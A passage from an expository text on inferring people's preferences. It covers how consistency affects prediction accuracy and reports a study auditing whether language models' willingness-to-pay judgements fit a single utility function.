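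Each person could show between zero and four violations. Each additional violation was associated with a drop in accuracy of 2.6 percentage points for predictions from choices and 4.1 for predictions from instructions. In Ellis and Huang's regression, the estimated accuracy of predictions from choices is about 78% for someone with no violations and 68% for someone with four. For predictions from instructions, it is about 77% and 61%.

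Consistency therefore predicted accuracy, which is a reason to be less confident in inferences about inconsistent people, but not to discard their choices. Choices had the largest advantage over instructions for the least consistent people, so making them write instructions when they failed the test would have served them worse. Letting people pick the method themselves would not have helped much either. When one method was more accurate for someone, they picked it only 56% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

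Ellis and Huang scored the predictions against people's later choices, which may repeat the same mistakes. The results therefore show how well the AI predicted people's choices, which may differ from how well it learned what they valued. They also can't show whether cycles would reduce accuracy in the same way.

### Auditing a language model's judgements

Rejecting inconsistent data is easier to justify when the judgements come from a language model, because no person's own judgements are excluded. Some systems give a language model a description of what someone wants, ask it how much that person would pay for various options, and fit a utility function to the answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether any single utility function could account for such answers in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*.

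Suppose two flights cost $300 each, and the model estimates that the person would pay up to $400 for the first and $350 for the second. If both estimates come from one utility function, the person would be indifferent between the flights if the second cost $50 less. Ford and colleagues asked the model for this price cut in a separate question and checked whether the answers agreed. In another test, they compared the model's answer for offers A and B with the sum of its answers for A and C and for C and B.

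They tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, with three descriptions of a person's wishes for each category and 15 repetitions of every question. No model passed overall. Five failed for all nine descriptions, and the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, failed for four. Even the best-fitting utility function typically missed the models' average answers by 2% to 6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels.

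This test is much stricter than a search for cycles, because the dollar amounts must agree as well as the order. Depending on the model, between 42% and 88% of the comparisons like the one with two flights had a detectable mismatch, but only 2% to 13% clearly reversed which option the person should prefer. An engineer who needs only the order would therefore reject far too much by requiring the amounts to match. With enough repetitions, the test will also detect mismatches too small to matter, which is why Ford and colleagues report the size of the mismatches.

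Ford and colleagues recommend repeating the audit in a new application before relying on such numbers, and suggest that designers may want a more consistent model. But they don't propose refusing all inference after a failure. They write that the inconsistencies alone don't make the judgements unusable, and they advise checking the judgements against human ones where possible. Their study had no human data, so it couldn't show which of two conflicting answers was closer to what the person wanted. They suggest putting the same questions to people, which would also show whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for.
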